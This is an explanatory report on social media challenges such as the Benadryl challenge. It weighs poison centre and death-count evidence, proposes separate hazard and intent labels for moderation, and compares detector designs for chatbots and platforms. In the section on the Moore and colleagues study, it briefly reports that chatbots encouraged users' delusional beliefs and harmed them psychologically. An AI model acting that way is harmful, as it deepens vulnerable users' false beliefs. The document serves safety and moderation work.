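*Impact of social media "challenges" on poison center case volume* (2024) looked for a connection between challenges and overdoses. The researchers used Google Trends to find when searches peaked for challenges involving laundry pods, nutmeg, cinnamon and diphenhydramine (an allergy drug sold in the United States as Benadryl). They then plotted the cases poison centres recorded among school-aged children in the three months before and after each peak.

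The analysis included 2,169 children, of whom 137 had a major health effect. Poisonings with each substance rose around when searches peaked. For diphenhydramine, 1,609 cases were suicidal, about six times the 266 cases of misuse or abuse, where one would expect to find most challenge participants. Across the study, most suicidal overdoses peaked one to two months after misuse did.

One explanation is that a challenge makes a method known. A few teenagers copy the videos, parents and reporters pass on warnings, and within weeks far more people know that an ordinary medicine can kill. Someone who is already suicidal may then choose it. This would explain the delay, but it wouldn't show that the challenge made anyone suicidal. It might not even show that more young people attempted suicide, since some might otherwise have taken a different drug.

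Another possible explanation is that both kinds of overdose rise and fall with something else, such as the school year. Suicide attempts among teenagers tend to rise during the school term and fall in the holidays, so a challenge that peaked in late summer would come just before an autumn rise that would have happened anyway. The searches may also be a result of the overdoses, because people look up a challenge after reading that it has put someone in hospital.

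The study can't distinguish between these explanations and acknowledges that it doesn't establish cause. It followed only substances used in a challenge, and poison centre records don't normally show what a child had been watching. A better test would also follow a similar pharmacy drug that no challenge had used. If suicidal overdoses with that drug rose just as much in the same months, the challenge would be a poor explanation. If they rose only for diphenhydramine, and the total for all drugs rose too, the evidence that the challenge was responsible would be fairly strong.

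The paper suggests that the delay may offer a chance to intervene. This seems worth exploring, because a rise in misuse could serve as an early warning whatever caused it. But the pattern comes from only four peaks in searches, so a health agency should check that it recurs before relying on it.

The Minnesota Department of Health also argues from timing. It reports that before 2020 the state's poison centre received almost no calls about intentional use of diphenhydramine by people under 25, and that the number "skyrocketed" as the challenge began. Such a sharp change is surprising because teenagers elsewhere were already taking the drug to get high in 2008. It would help to know whether the centre changed how it recorded calls. The pandemic also began in 2020, which makes it hard to isolate the challenge's effect.

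Asking patients is more direct. A hospital system in Fort Worth, Texas, treated three teenagers for diphenhydramine overdoses in one week in May 2020. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Clinicians warn of Benadryl overdoses linked to viral TikTok challenge*, a nurse practitioner there said that all three had seen videos on TikTok and that none had been trying to harm themselves. Three patients can't show how common this was, but they are better evidence that videos led to some overdoses than two lines rising together on a graph. They are not evidence about the suicidal overdoses, which were far more common.

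### The Benadryl reports of 2026

The Benadryl challenge returned to the news in June 2026, when America's Poison Centers warned of a rise in diphenhydramine (Benadryl) cases among people aged 13 to 19 in *Increase in Diphenhydramine Abuse Among Teens Reported to U.S. Poison Centers* (2026). These cases rose from 10,068 in 2024 to 13,284 in 2025, an increase of 31.9 percent, while teenage cases for all substances rose by 5.1 percent. In the first five months of 2026 there were 6,179 cases involving only diphenhydramine, more than twice as many as in the same months of 2025.

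These figures come from two different counts. Cases "involving" diphenhydramine can include other drugs, unlike "diphenhydramine-only" cases. A like-for-like comparison shows that cases more than doubled. Projecting the 6,179 cases over a full year gives about 14,800, only 12 percent above the 2025 figure of 13,284, but that comparison mixes the two counts. *Poison centers link growing Benadryl abuse among teens* (Fox News, 2026) wrongly describes the rise from 10,068 to 13,284 as cases involving diphenhydramine "alone".

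Figures from America's Poison Centers don't support its suggestion that the increase comes mainly from teenagers taking the drug to get high, rather than from mistakes with medicine. Intentional abuse made up about 816 of the 6,179 diphenhydramine-only cases in 2026, or 13.2 percent. The total had more than doubled from the same months of 2025, an increase of at least 3,090 cases. Even if none of the 2025 cases had been abuse, abuse could account for only about a quarter of that increase.

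Poison centres may have recorded some teenagers who wanted to get high under another heading, such as misuse or an unknown reason. Counting them would raise the share of abuse cases, but there would have to be many of them for abuse to be the main cause. The advisory contrasts abuse with accidents and gives no figure for suicide attempts, which seem the most likely explanation for most of the other 5,363 cases. In the 2024 poison centre study, misuse made up 14 percent of diphenhydramine cases that were either misuse or suicidal. This percentage isn't strictly comparable with the advisory's, because the advisory's total also includes accidents, but the pattern seems similar.

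The share of cases coded as abuse has risen from 7.3 percent in 2020. This is some evidence that more teenagers are taking the drug to get high, and social media may be one reason. But the challenge first spread in 2020, so if it were the main influence, the share might have been high that year too. Teenagers can also abuse the drug without having heard of any challenge. If the coding is roughly right, 816 is therefore closer to a maximum number of challenge participants than an estimate.

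Washington Poison Center's *Rising Teen Overdoses from Diphenhydramine* (2026) reports a similar rise in the state, from an average of 32 teenage cases a month in 2025 to 52 a month in the first quarter of 2026. It mentions online content that presents the drug as a cheap way to get high, but also that some young people use it to harm themselves. A parent who reads only about the challenge could miss the possibility of self-harm.

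Reporters often connected the cases to the challenge with the word "amid". The ABC News headline *Amid social media challenge, calls to poison centers for Benadryl among teens* (2026) is accurate, since the calls and the challenge happened at the same time, but many readers will take it to mean that the challenge caused the calls.

### Three deaths in Connecticut

Reporting on three deaths in Connecticut shows how a possible link can come to be reported as fact. The children died from apparent diphenhydramine overdoses within two months. *3 Connecticut children die from apparent diphenhydramine overdoses* (Najib, 2026) reported that the state's Office of the Child Advocate said on 10 June it could not confirm a connection with the Benadryl challenge. A picture caption in ABC7 Chicago's *3 children's deaths tied to Benadryl overdoses amid social media challenge* (2026) described the overdoses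 as "connected to social media trend". PhillyVoice (2026) later wrote that news reports had linked the deaths to the trend, and added the case of a 15-year-old girl in Oklahoma who was brain dead after an overdose.

Katie Couric Media's *The Benadryl Challenge Isn't Going Away* (2026), which the public health researcher Andrew Yockey first published in The Conversation, states that four American teenagers died "participating" in the challenge in May and June, but doesn't identify them. The number would match the three Connecticut children and the girl in Oklahoma. If they are the four, the article leaves out the child advocate's doubt. The University of Illinois College of Applied Health Sciences' *The Benadryl Challenge isn't going away* (2026) repeats the claim on the university's website, but Yockey is still its only source.

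The child advocate did not rule the challenge out, and investigators may yet find that one or more of the children took part. But they would first have to exclude the possibility that the deaths resulted from self-harm unrelated to the challenge. According to the same statement, an average of 17 children a day go to emergency departments in Connecticut for self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or about 1,000 visits in the two months in which the three children died. The evidence made public in June documents the deaths but does not support a link to the challenge.

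### Where the figure of 131 deaths comes from

Yockey's article also contains the largest estimate of deaths from the challenge. It says the challenge may have caused as many as 131 deaths in the United States between 2020 and 2024, citing "one study" that it doesn't name. Other published counts are much lower. HealthDay's *Dangerous TikTok Challenge Still Active Five Years Later* (2025) reports at least one death, and MedShadow's *Benadryl Has Been Trusted for Decades. Many Doctors Say It Shouldn’t Be* reports at least three.

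| Source | Deaths attributed to the challenge | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| HealthDay | At least one | A 13-year-old boy in Ohio who took the drug at home with friends in April 2023, according to CNN |
| MedShadow | At least three teenagers | A journal article |
| Katie Couric Media | Up to 131 between 2020 and 2024 | A study that the article doesn't name |
| Katie Couric Media | Four in May and June 2026 | None |

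The figure of 131 most likely comes from research that Noelia Swymeler, a paediatric resident in Oklahoma, presented at a 2025 conference of the American Academy of Pediatrics. She used the Adverse Event Reporting System of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which collects reports of suspected harm from medicines. After removing duplicates and reports that named other suspect ingredients, she had 413 reports about people aged 10 to 25 between 2013 and 2024.

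Her abstract doesn't give the number of deaths, but MedShadow reports that more than half of the cases in this analysis were fatal, which would mean at least 207 deaths over the twelve years. A total of 131 for the last five of those years is therefore plausible, but it is only a guess that the estimate comes from this analysis.

If the guess is right, the 131 are young people whose deaths were reported to the FDA in connection with diphenhydramine. We can't attribute all of these deaths to the challenge. Swymeler excluded reports in which the reason for taking the drug didn't fit her study, but the abstract doesn't list those reasons, and some of the remaining deaths may well be suicides.

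Her own forecast shows how many reports to expect without a challenge. She fitted a statistical model to the monthly reports up to April 2020 and projected it to the end of 2024. The projection never fell below 2.13 reports a month, or at least 119 reports over the 56 months. Any method that attributes every report, or every death, to the challenge fails to account for these expected reports.

Swymeler named seven months in which reports exceeded the forecast. The increase may be real, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Monthly reports had reached 16 before the challenge existed, more than twice the highest value the model later predicted, so a single high month could have occurred without it. The projection also starts in May 2020, shortly after the pandemic began, and a model based on earlier years can't separate the pandemic's effects from the challenge's. The abstract includes the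 caveat that the increase "may not be directly attributed" to the challenge. In the press release, Swymeler said that the spikes show "just how powerful and dangerous social media trends can be."

The database is also a poor guide to how often people die. In *Respiratory drugs and psychiatric adverse events in children and adolescents*, which used the same system, 105 of the 278 psychiatric reports about diphenhydramine in young people (38 percent) involved a death, compared with 167 of 6,168 (less than 3 percent) for montelukast, an asthma drug. This is probably partly because people are more likely to report an overdose if somebody dies.

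The FDA warned the public about the challenge in 2020 because it knew of news reports of teenagers being hospitalised or dying. It said it was still investigating those reports, so the warning doesn't establish the number of deaths either. A credible count would examine each death using toxicology results, phone data and witness accounts. By that standard, the Ohio boy's death is a strong case because his friends were there, but nobody has published enough about most of the others to judge them.

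### Whether challenges cause suicide

*Social media use of adolescents who died by suicide* (Balt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2023) is the most relevant study. It is based on a psychological autopsy, in which researchers reconstruct a person's life by interviewing people who knew them. It uses interviews with 37 parents and 18 peers of 35 young people aged 14 to 19 who died by suicide in the Netherlands in 2017, 43 percent of all adolescent suicides there that year.

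Five of the 35 had taken part in challenges. One boy had tried a choking challenge, and one girl had made herself ill in a challenge meant to help her lose weight. Another girl had contacted a supposed Blue Whale curator, but as far as the interviewees knew, she never did any of the more dangerous tasks. No interviewee attributed a suicide to a challenge, though some thought challenges could encourage impulsive behaviour in young people already at risk.

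One reason to take this result seriously is that the interviewees may have exaggerated the harm of social media. Balt and colleagues warn of this because bereaved parents often look for an explanation and the interviewers asked specifically about social media. If the interviewees did exaggerate, we would expect at least a few of them to blame a challenge.

However, many parents knew little about what their children did online. In twelve cases, the interviewees described secret or anonymous activity, so five is a minimum. The interviews also took place up to two and a half years after the deaths. The sample of 35 is small, too. Even if it was random and the interviewees were always right, challenges could cause up to about 8 percent of adolescent suicides and a sample of this size might still include no such case.

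The study has no control group either, so it can't show whether challenges were more common among these young people than among others. In the survey that TikTok commissioned from Praesidio Safeguarding in 2021, which Evans reported, 21 percent of teenagers said they had taken part in some kind of online challenge, compared with 14 percent in the Dutch study. The comparison is very rough because the survey covered other countries and later years, and the teenagers answered for themselves. It doesn't show that challenges protect people, but it also gives no sign that those who died had joined challenges unusually often.

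Only 2 percent of the teenagers in the survey had taken part in a challenge they considered risky, and 0.3 percent in one they called really dangerous. These figures help show the scale of the problem, but not what happens to participants. The survey had roughly 10,000 respondents, including parents and teachers, so 0.3 percent of the teenagers is fewer than about 30 people. The survey also couldn't include those who had died.

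Of the children in the survey who had seen a hoax, 31 percent reported a negative effect, and 63 percent of those said it had affected their mental health. That is about one in five of all who had seen a hoax, which is a good reason to comfort frightened children. But the survey didn't measure whether any of them harmed themselves as a result, so it isn't evidence that hoaxes cause self-harm.

The interviewees in the Dutch study did sometimes blame what other people had done online. They connected suicides with severe bullying and with sexual abuse or blackmail. A boy at school had repeatedly asked one girl when she was going to kill herself. Residents of a care facility had threatened to publish sexual images of another. Peers had pressed two of the young people to harm themselves or attempt suicide. These accounts involve one person pressuring another, so they resemble the incitement in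 the Budeikin case and the coercion in the 764 case much more than a public challenge.

Some of the girls in the study also belonged to online groups where young people with eating disorders or other mental health problems shared their experiences, including self-harm. A friend of one girl said this sometimes became a competition to be the most unwell. Members posted about themselves and tried to outdo each other, much as people do in a challenge, but the competition had no name, so a search for known challenges would not have found it. Most of the girls in these groups were already ill, so the groups probably didn't start the problem, but their families feared that the groups made it worse.

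### Accidents, self-harm and suicide in the wrong category

All of these counts depend on somebody's judgement about what a young person intended, and the young person may be dead, confused or afraid to say. Self-harm is sometimes recorded as an accident, or an accident as self-harm.

An accidental death can look like a suicide, especially if the young person was alone. Busse and colleagues include a Norwegian review of 41 suicides among young people, which identified two choking game deaths, and an Australian review of 69 cases of asphyxia, which identified none. Two out of 110 is a small share, but it means some families may have been told that their child wanted to die when the death was an accident.

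A suicide or suicide attempt can also be mistaken for a challenge. Relatives may find an accident easier to bear, and may have seen a challenge in the news that seems to explain the death. A teenager in hospital may blame a TikTok trend to avoid questions about suicide. A few of the 99 deaths in the choking game review could be suicides, because the review relied on the original authors to recognise which cases were suicidal.

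Because suicidal overdoses are so much more common than misuse, errors in recording intent affect the misuse count more. If 5 percent of the 1,609 diphenhydramine cases that poison centres recorded as suicidal were really misuse, correcting them would add about 80 cases to the 266 recorded as misuse, an increase of 30 percent. If 5 percent of the 266 were really suicidal, correcting them would add only 13 cases to the 1,609, an increase of less than 1 percent. The number of challenge participants is therefore the less reliable figure, and a small change in how staff record intent could look like a new trend.

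People recording a case can reduce the confusion by noting separately what the young person said, what their friends said or their phone showed, and who first mentioned the challenge. HealthDay describes a 13-year-old girl in South Carolina who survived a Benadryl overdose in September 2025. She told doctors a friend had said she could get high on the drug. Her mother then checked the girl's phone and found she had been watching TikTok videos of young people taking it. A record that said only "Benadryl challenge" would leave out the friend, who may also need help.

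## Deciding what to flag: act, intent and frame

"Benadryl challenge" would make a poor moderation rule, just as it makes a poor hospital record. A platform that bans the challenge by name would miss a teenager who takes the drug on camera and calls it something else, and would flag a pharmacist who explains the danger. Spellings also vary. In *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok*, Grant-Allen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied popular videos under ten hashtags about self-harm and suicide. At least three of the hashtags were misspelled, and one of those had 583 million views. Some misspellings may be typing errors, but users also alter words on purpose to get past TikTok's filters.

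A rule lasts longer if it describes the act. For the Superman challenge, a reviewer could flag any video in which people throw somebody through the air with nothing soft underneath. That rule would have worked before the challenge had a name, and it does not flag a gymnastics club practising over a foam pit. A quick test of a draft rule is to delete the challenge's name and see whether two reviewers would still remove the same videos. The name is worth keeping in a separate field so people can search for it.

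### Two labels instead of one

Reviewers can give each message one label for hazard and another for intent. To judge hazard, the reviewer assumes the person does exactly what the message describes. "Serious" means an ordinary attempt could plausibly kill or cause lasting injury, "low" means it couldn't, and "unclear" is for messages with too little detail about the act. The reviewer should also write down the injury they have in mind, because colleagues are most likely to disagree about that.

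The reviewer labels intent, meaning a wish to be hurt or to die, as "stated", "possible" or "none seen", and copies out the words that support the choice. "None seen" is more accurate than "none" because a post may not reveal the person's intent. Grant-Allen and colleagues decided against sorting their videos by suicidal intent because they could not reliably infer it from a post unless the person stated it. One video promised a list of reasons why its creator was still alive and then showed a black screen. The right label is "possible", because the creator may have been coping well and making a bleak joke, or may not have been joking.

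Under this scheme, the girl with the trampoline gets "serious" for hazard and "none seen" for intent. The fifteen-year-old's last chapter gets "low" for hazard because it describes no dangerous act, and "possible" for intent because it may be about the writer.

A single "self-harm" label doesn't work well for the girl. She doesn't want to be hurt, so a reviewer who follows the clinical definition leaves her unlabelled and nobody talks to her about the roof, but broadening the label to include her would group her with people who want to die.

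The single label also makes careful reviewers look unreliable. Suppose a school has 100 messages to review. Ten hint at a wish to die, 20 describe dangerous dares and 70 are harmless. One reviewer counts dares as self-harm and labels 30 messages, while another doesn't and labels ten. They agree on 80 of the 100, but two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on 66. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Here it is (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.41, which is mediocre. The reviewers read every message the same way and disagreed only about what "self-harm" means, so they could have agreed on all 100 if they had used separate labels for hazard and intent.

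The first reviewer's labels are also a problem for training a classifier. Two-thirds of the messages labeled "self-harm" are dares, so the classifier would learn more about stunts than about suicide.

Someone should review a message if the hazard is serious or if intent is possible or stated, and should review it immediately if both apply.

### Age, immediacy and who is at risk

Age changes both the hazard of an act and what a platform should do about a post. Vys' *[What It Takes] To Write LLM-Friendly Content Moderation Policy* describes two versions of a teenage self-harm policy written by Vys, which works on child safety, one for ages 13 to 15 and one for ages 13 to 17. Under the first, a platform removes posts that express active suicidal thoughts, while under the second it keeps them behind a warning and out of feeds and search results. Vys acknowledges that the evidence for treating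 younger teenagers differently is incomplete and says it chose to be cautious.

A post's wording is the same whatever the user's age, so age belongs in its own field. A reviewer who later learns that a user is 14 rather than 17 can then change the action without judging the message again. The field should also show where the age came from, since a birthday from a sign-up form is weaker evidence than a mention of Year 9 homework. Removing the post doesn't help the person who wrote it, so someone still has to follow up.

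Immediacy can be "now", "dated", "no time given" or "past". Past self-harm is still a reason to ask how the person is now, because research cited by Grant-Allen and colleagues found that it predicted later suicide, whatever the person had intended at the time.

The person at risk may be the writer, a friend the writer is worried about, or viewers who might copy a video. Even trained annotators mix these up. In a 2026 study of chat logs, a chatbot begged a user to put down a knife. A language model and one of three human annotators labelled the message as discouraging violence against others, but on review the researchers thought the user was probably the one in danger.

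The reviewer should record the frame last. "It's only a story" may well be true, but a reviewer who writes it first will probably let it influence how they read everything else.

### How existing rules define a harmful challenge

British law already separates stunts from self-harm. The *Online Safety Act 2023* puts content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide or "an act of deliberate self-injury" in its strictest category for children. Section 62 covers content that does the same for "a challenge or stunt highly likely to result in serious injury". Platforms must have systems designed to keep suicide and self-injury content from children of any age, while for stunts they must protect the age groups they judge to be at risk.

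The regulator Ofcom has published codes of practice with measures platforms can take to meet these duties, and its *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025) helps them decide which content the measures apply to. The guidance defines serious injury as significant, lasting or permanent physical harm, or psychiatric harm. Platforms should consider both how likely children are to copy a stunt and how likely it is to injure them, even if adults could do it safely. Detailed instructions make copying more likely, as does encouragement from other young people. A "do not try this at home" warning may count in a video's favour, but Ofcom points out that some people add one to avoid detection.

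Content can count as encouraging a stunt even if the person who posted it meant no harm, but intent matters for the crime of encouraging suicide or serious self-harm. A boy who posts a blackout video because he finds it funny may therefore have committed no crime, but the platform still has to protect children from his video. A reviewer should keep the poster's intent separate from the intent of whoever tries the stunt.

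Ofcom's examples are broader than the Act's wording. They include challenges that "could cause serious injury", such as sitting on the edge of a tall building. Most people who do that don't fall, so it is hard to call an injury "highly likely" in the everyday sense. Ofcom's reading seems better for protecting children, because even a small chance of death is too much to risk for a video, but a platform's lawyers could reasonably object to it.

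Ofcom also gives the ice bucket challenge as an example of a challenge with no risk of serious injury, but Kobilke and Markiewitz put it in their high-danger group because of cold shock. Reviewers who wrote down the injury they had in mind could at least identify what they disagreed about.

TikTok sets a much lower bar. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies, the guidelines that took effect on 13 September 2025 ban posts showing or encouraging a dangerous dare or stunt if it "could lead to physical harm". Read literally, that includes minor injuries such as a sprained ankle. Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a log of rule changes, records TikTok's announcement that new guidelines would replace these on 24 September 2026, so anyone quoting the 2025 wording should date it and check the new text.

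TikTok's *Online challenges*, a page of safety advice, has better questions for judging hazard. It asks whether the person in the video has special training, what they did to reduce the risk, and whether that was enough or "did they just get lucky?" A reviewer who asks these questions won't rate a stunt as safe just because one person landed well. A TikTok report to Singapore's regulator is less helpful. In describing the app's content levels, it mentions "dangerous stunts by non-professionals without serious physical harm". If "without serious physical harm" refers to what happened in the video, a lucky landing could change the video's level.

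Context can also change how a platform treats a dangerous act. Under Google's *Harmful or dangerous content policy*, YouTube may restrict a video to adults rather than remove it if, for example, the video explains the risks.

These rules were mostly written for posts. A child's question to a chatbot usually doesn't promote anything, so chatbot companies also need rules about conversations. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced six such policies, including "Dangerous activities and challenges" and "Romantic or violent roleplay". Each policy is written as a prompt, which a developer gives to a classifier called gpt-oss-safeguard along with a message. The classifier then picks the policy label that fits the message. OpenAI warns that poorly defined policies can leave gaps or filter too much, and calls its own policies a starting point. OpenAI's *Teen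 Safety Policy Pack* also includes test data, so developers who edit a policy can check the effect of their changes.

None of the six policies is named for suicide or self-harm, although OpenAI says the pack leaves out some of its internal policies. A developer who used only this pack would probably have a rule for the trampoline but not for the fifteen-year-old's chapter.

Promptfoo, which makes tests for AI systems, includes a test of role-play with minors in its *Teen Safety Plugins*. Four of the plugins share names with policies in OpenAI's pack, though the tests may not match OpenAI's wording. A chatbot can pass the role-play test if it writes "non-immersive third-person fiction", but not if it acts out physical violence in the first or second person. This rule is a sensible way to keep a chatbot from playing an attacker, but it would be a poor way to look for suicide risk, because a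 teenager can write about their own plans in the third person.

### Separating literal from figurative statements

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes the annotators' confusion over the knife. The study analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. In many of the conversations, the chatbot had encouraged the user's false beliefs. The researchers wrote a codebook of 28 codes, each with a description and examples, and had a language model apply it to the logs.

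The code for suicidal or self-harm intent requires an explicit statement. The user must express a present or future wish, intention or plan to die or to cause themselves serious physical harm. Annotators exclude:

- figures of speech, such as "I died laughing";
- statements about someone else's self-harm;
- intentions that the user had only in the past;
- drug and alcohol abuse, unless the user explicitly connects it with suicide or self-harm;
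- text that isn't addressed to the chatbot, such as a document written for someone else.

The codebook includes a song lyric about suicide as a negative example. The language model scored each message from 0 to 10. It also read the three messages before it, but was instructed to use them only to clear up ambiguity. The researchers counted only scores of 9 or more for this code.

To check the results, the researchers took ten messages the model had flagged for suicidal intent and ten chosen at random. Three people labelled the messages without seeing the model's answers. All three agreed on 18 of the 20 (multi-rater kappa 0.856). The model also matched the majority label on 18 (kappa 0.80), and both of its errors were false positives. Agreement across all 28 codes was lower, at 0.613 among the three people and 0.566 between the model and the majority.

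Twenty messages is a very small test. Because the model had flagged exactly half of them, one more disagreement would have lowered its kappa from 0.80 to 0.70. A larger check for false positives is more reassuring. Two of the researchers read all 81 messages the model had flagged for suicidal intent and confirmed 69 (85 percent), though they confirmed only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts (62 percent).

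Neither check shows how many suicidal messages the model missed. It missed none in the sample of 20, but only 69 of more than 390,000 messages were confirmed cases, so ten random messages would almost never include one.

The study is fairly good evidence that people can agree on explicit statements once they have clear exclusions, but it wasn't designed to find disguised risk in young people. The four participants who gave their age were between 30 and 55. Moore and colleagues recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for choosing messages for humans to read. They also note that people may use euphemisms for suicide, and that they needed many rounds of revision before the model could separate role-play from sincere statements reasonably well.

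In the two-label scheme, the code covers only "stated" intent, so it excludes the fifteen-year-old's chapter by design. That makes sense for researchers who want a trustworthy count, but a school or chatbot company also has to find the cases that are only "possible".

The logs also show that a user can stop treating a conversation as fiction. One person spent a long time writing a screenplay with a chatbot that played a recurring character, and fell in love with that character. Another discussed science fiction and came to believe they were a character with supernatural powers. Both were adults with delusions rather than teenagers with suicidal thoughts, but their cases are a good reason to label a long role-play more than once.

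### Signals that the frame covers real risk

Six signals can move a story, joke or game from "none seen" to "possible", or show that somebody else is putting the writer in danger. Each also has an ordinary explanation.

| Signal | Innocent explanation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A character shares the writer's age, hobbies or recent loss | Young writers use what they know | Clinical judgement |
| The writer asks for practical detail that the story doesn't need | They want the scene to feel real, or are curious | Clinical judgement |
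| "He" becomes "I" | A typing slip, or a change of narrator | Clinical judgement, with indirect research |
| The writer mentions a date, or has means at hand | A homework deadline, or an object found in most homes | Clinical practice, with indirect research |
| The writer wants to keep it secret | Privacy, embarrassment or a surprise | Some research, but no comparison group |
| Another person sets tasks that get harder | A game with levels, or a training plan | Documented cases |

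A detail that the writer shares with a character matters more when it is recent and painful. A reviewer learns very little from a hero who plays the writer's instrument, but has reason to ask about the writer if the hero has just lost the same friend as the writer and is now saying goodbye.

The reviewer can ask whether a reader would notice if a practical detail were missing. Readers need to know that the hero is in danger, but they don't need enough detail to copy him. Leaving it out changes the story little, so it does little harm even if the reviewer has misjudged the writer.

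Research on depression doesn't show that a single shift from "he" to "I" in a story means anything. Researchers have found that people with depression use words like "I" and "me" somewhat more than other people do, but that is an average over a lot of text.

Clinicians ask about access to means, as the professional in *Beyond the Single Turn* recommended, and Moore and colleagues' code covers both access to means and signs that an act is imminent. Countries that have made a common method harder to get have seen fewer suicides, which supports asking what a person has within reach but doesn't show that a date in a message predicts an attempt.

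The research on secrecy mostly describes people already known to have self-harmed or died by suicide. Some people in Grant-Allen and colleagues' videos feared that others would find out about their self-harm, and said guilt stopped them from telling those close to them. Some young people in the Dutch study of adolescent suicides had also been secretive online. Neither study compared these young people with others, and most teenagers hide something from their parents. A child planning a stunt also has a reason to keep it secret, since an adult would stop it.

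The last signal is about another person's intent. The Budeikin and 764 cases show that adults have pushed young people to harm themselves, though nobody knows how often a child who mentions tasks is being pushed in this way. If the tasks hurt the child or come with threats, a reviewer should act even if this is the only signal.

Turning the table into a points system would be a mistake, because the signals overlap and nobody has measured how much weight each should have in teenagers' stories. For example, someone writing about their own loss is more likely to slip into "I". One or two of the weaker signals justify asking the writer a question, and a date together with means at hand justifies asking straight away.

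### Three pairs of messages

The six messages below are invented. Within each pair the words are the same or nearly so, and the context changes the labels.

| Message | Context | Hazard | Intent | Age, immediacy and who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone else has been across, so it's my turn tonight." | The writer is at an outdoor centre, talking about a rope bridge with harnesses. | Low: bruises | None seen | 13; tonight; the writer |
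| "Everyone else has been across, so it's my turn tonight." | The writer is talking about a frozen reservoir near home. | Serious: falling through the ice | None seen | 13; tonight; the writer and any friends who follow |
| "He gives his guitar away and says goodbye to everyone. Does that sound real?" | The writer is finishing a school story about a boy who emigrates. | Low: no dangerous act | None seen | 16; no time given; nobody |
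| "He gives my guitar away and says goodbye to everyone. Does that sound real?" | The writer said earlier that they had given away their own guitar and wouldn't need a bus pass after Friday. | Unclear: no act described | Possible | 16; Friday; the writer |
| "Task 12 done. He says the next one is harder and I can't tell anyone." | The writer's brother has set up a treasure hunt for their mother's birthday. | Low: no dangerous act | None seen | 11; now; nobody |
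| "Task 12 done. He says the next one is harder and I can't tell anyone." | A stranger online has threatened to post a picture of the writer. | Unclear: tasks unknown | None seen | 11; now; the writer, from the stranger |

A filter for words about death or injury would flag none of these messages. The code for suicidal intent in Moore and colleagues' study would also exclude all six, because nobody states that intent explicitly. Excluding the child at the reservoir would be right, since the child is in danger but doesn't want to be hurt. Excluding the message about "my guitar" might be a mistake. A system that read only the three previous messages might miss the remark about the bus pass.

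A reviewer could also easily miss the child with the online stranger if the scheme recorded only hazard and intent, because she shows no wish to be hurt and the reviewer doesn't know what the tasks are. The entry for who is at risk, and from whom, should lead someone to respond to her quickly.

The guitar message could still be harmless. "My" may be a typo, and the writer's family may be moving house on Friday. A reviewer can't settle that by rereading the message, but someone who asks the writer what is happening on Friday might.

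## Building a detector and setting its threshold

A chatbot company with a billion users can't have staff ask each one what they meant, so it relies on software to pick out the conversations that should lead to a help message, a question to the user or review by a person. The software's developers must decide what it reads and how strong the evidence must be before it flags a conversation.

### Four designs under a play or fiction frame

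A keyword list flags any message that contains a listed word or phrase. It is instant and takes little compute, and anyone can see why it flagged a message. When risk is presented as a game, a dare or a story, the list is close to useless on its own, because it misses messages like those about the trampoline and the guitar and flags most horror stories. It is still worth having to catch blunt statements when slower systems are down. A match can send a message for a closer look, but no message should ever be treated as safe because it didn't match.

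A single-message classifier learns from labelled examples. It may first convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. This lets it catch a wish to die expressed in words that nobody thought to list. How it handles fiction depends on the training data. If the examples included hardly any stories, it will treat a grim last chapter like a real disclosure. If annotators marked every story as harmless, it will learn to pass anything that reads like a story. Because it reads only one message at a time, no training will help it connect a message to the remark about the bus pass in a different one.

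A language model can instead apply a written policy. This is probably the easiest design to correct, because staff can see which rule led to a decision and change the policy in an afternoon. Where the policy has no rule, the model has to classify the message without one. *Beyond Simulations* includes the policy its researchers used to audit Ash, a mental health chatbot. That policy has detailed rules for exaggeration and metaphor but none for stories, role-play or games. It also lists giving away possessions and final-sounding goodbyes as signs of risk, so a model that followed it closely might flag the school story about the boy who emigrates. Anyone borrowing the policy should add a rule that distinguishes a character's goodbye from the writer's own.

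A detector that reads the whole conversation, or the account's history, can connect the guitar with the bus pass. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its tests, safe responses improved by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 percent when the signs were spread over several chats. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90.

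The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual errors are a particular problem when the user is writing fiction. If a summary records that the user gave away a guitar when only the hero of their story did, every later chat starts from a false premise.

Designers can combine these approaches, for example by giving a language model both a policy and the full conversation. The table shows how each would probably handle three of the invented cases.

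| Design | The girl's trampoline jump | The "my guitar" message | The father's forwarded warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Misses it | Misses it | Flags it |
| Classifier of single messages | Catches it only if the training data included stunts | Probably misses it | May flag it, because the words resemble a disclosure |
| Language model with a written policy | Catches it if the policy covers dangerous acts | Probably misses it without the remark about the bus pass | Passes it if the policy has a rule for warnings about other people |
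| Detector that reads the conversation or history | Catches it only if its rules or training cover dangerous acts | Can connect it with the bus pass | Probably passes it, unless it reacts to the words alone |

### Coded words and video

Software can catch common changes in spelling by turning look-alike symbols back into letters, collapsing repeated letters and accepting close matches. Each step also makes it flag more harmless words. Abbreviations cause even more false matches, because the same two letters can stand for many different things.

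Lists cannot catch private codes. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later sent only the symbols, Ash's safety classifier did not trigger. The chatbot recognised them and offered crisis resources, presumably because it could draw on the user's earlier explanation.

The danger in a video may appear only in the images. A detector that reads only captions and hashtags will miss a clip captioned "best day ever" that shows a child walking across a frozen reservoir. A challenge's name isn't enough to show whether a video is dangerous either, since a Kiki challenge video can be harmless or dangerous.

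A video detector has to examine the pictures, transcribe the speech and read any text on the screen. If it checks only one frame every few seconds, it can miss a fall that takes less than a second. The landing may also be missing from the video, because the person who posts a stunt can cut the clip before it.

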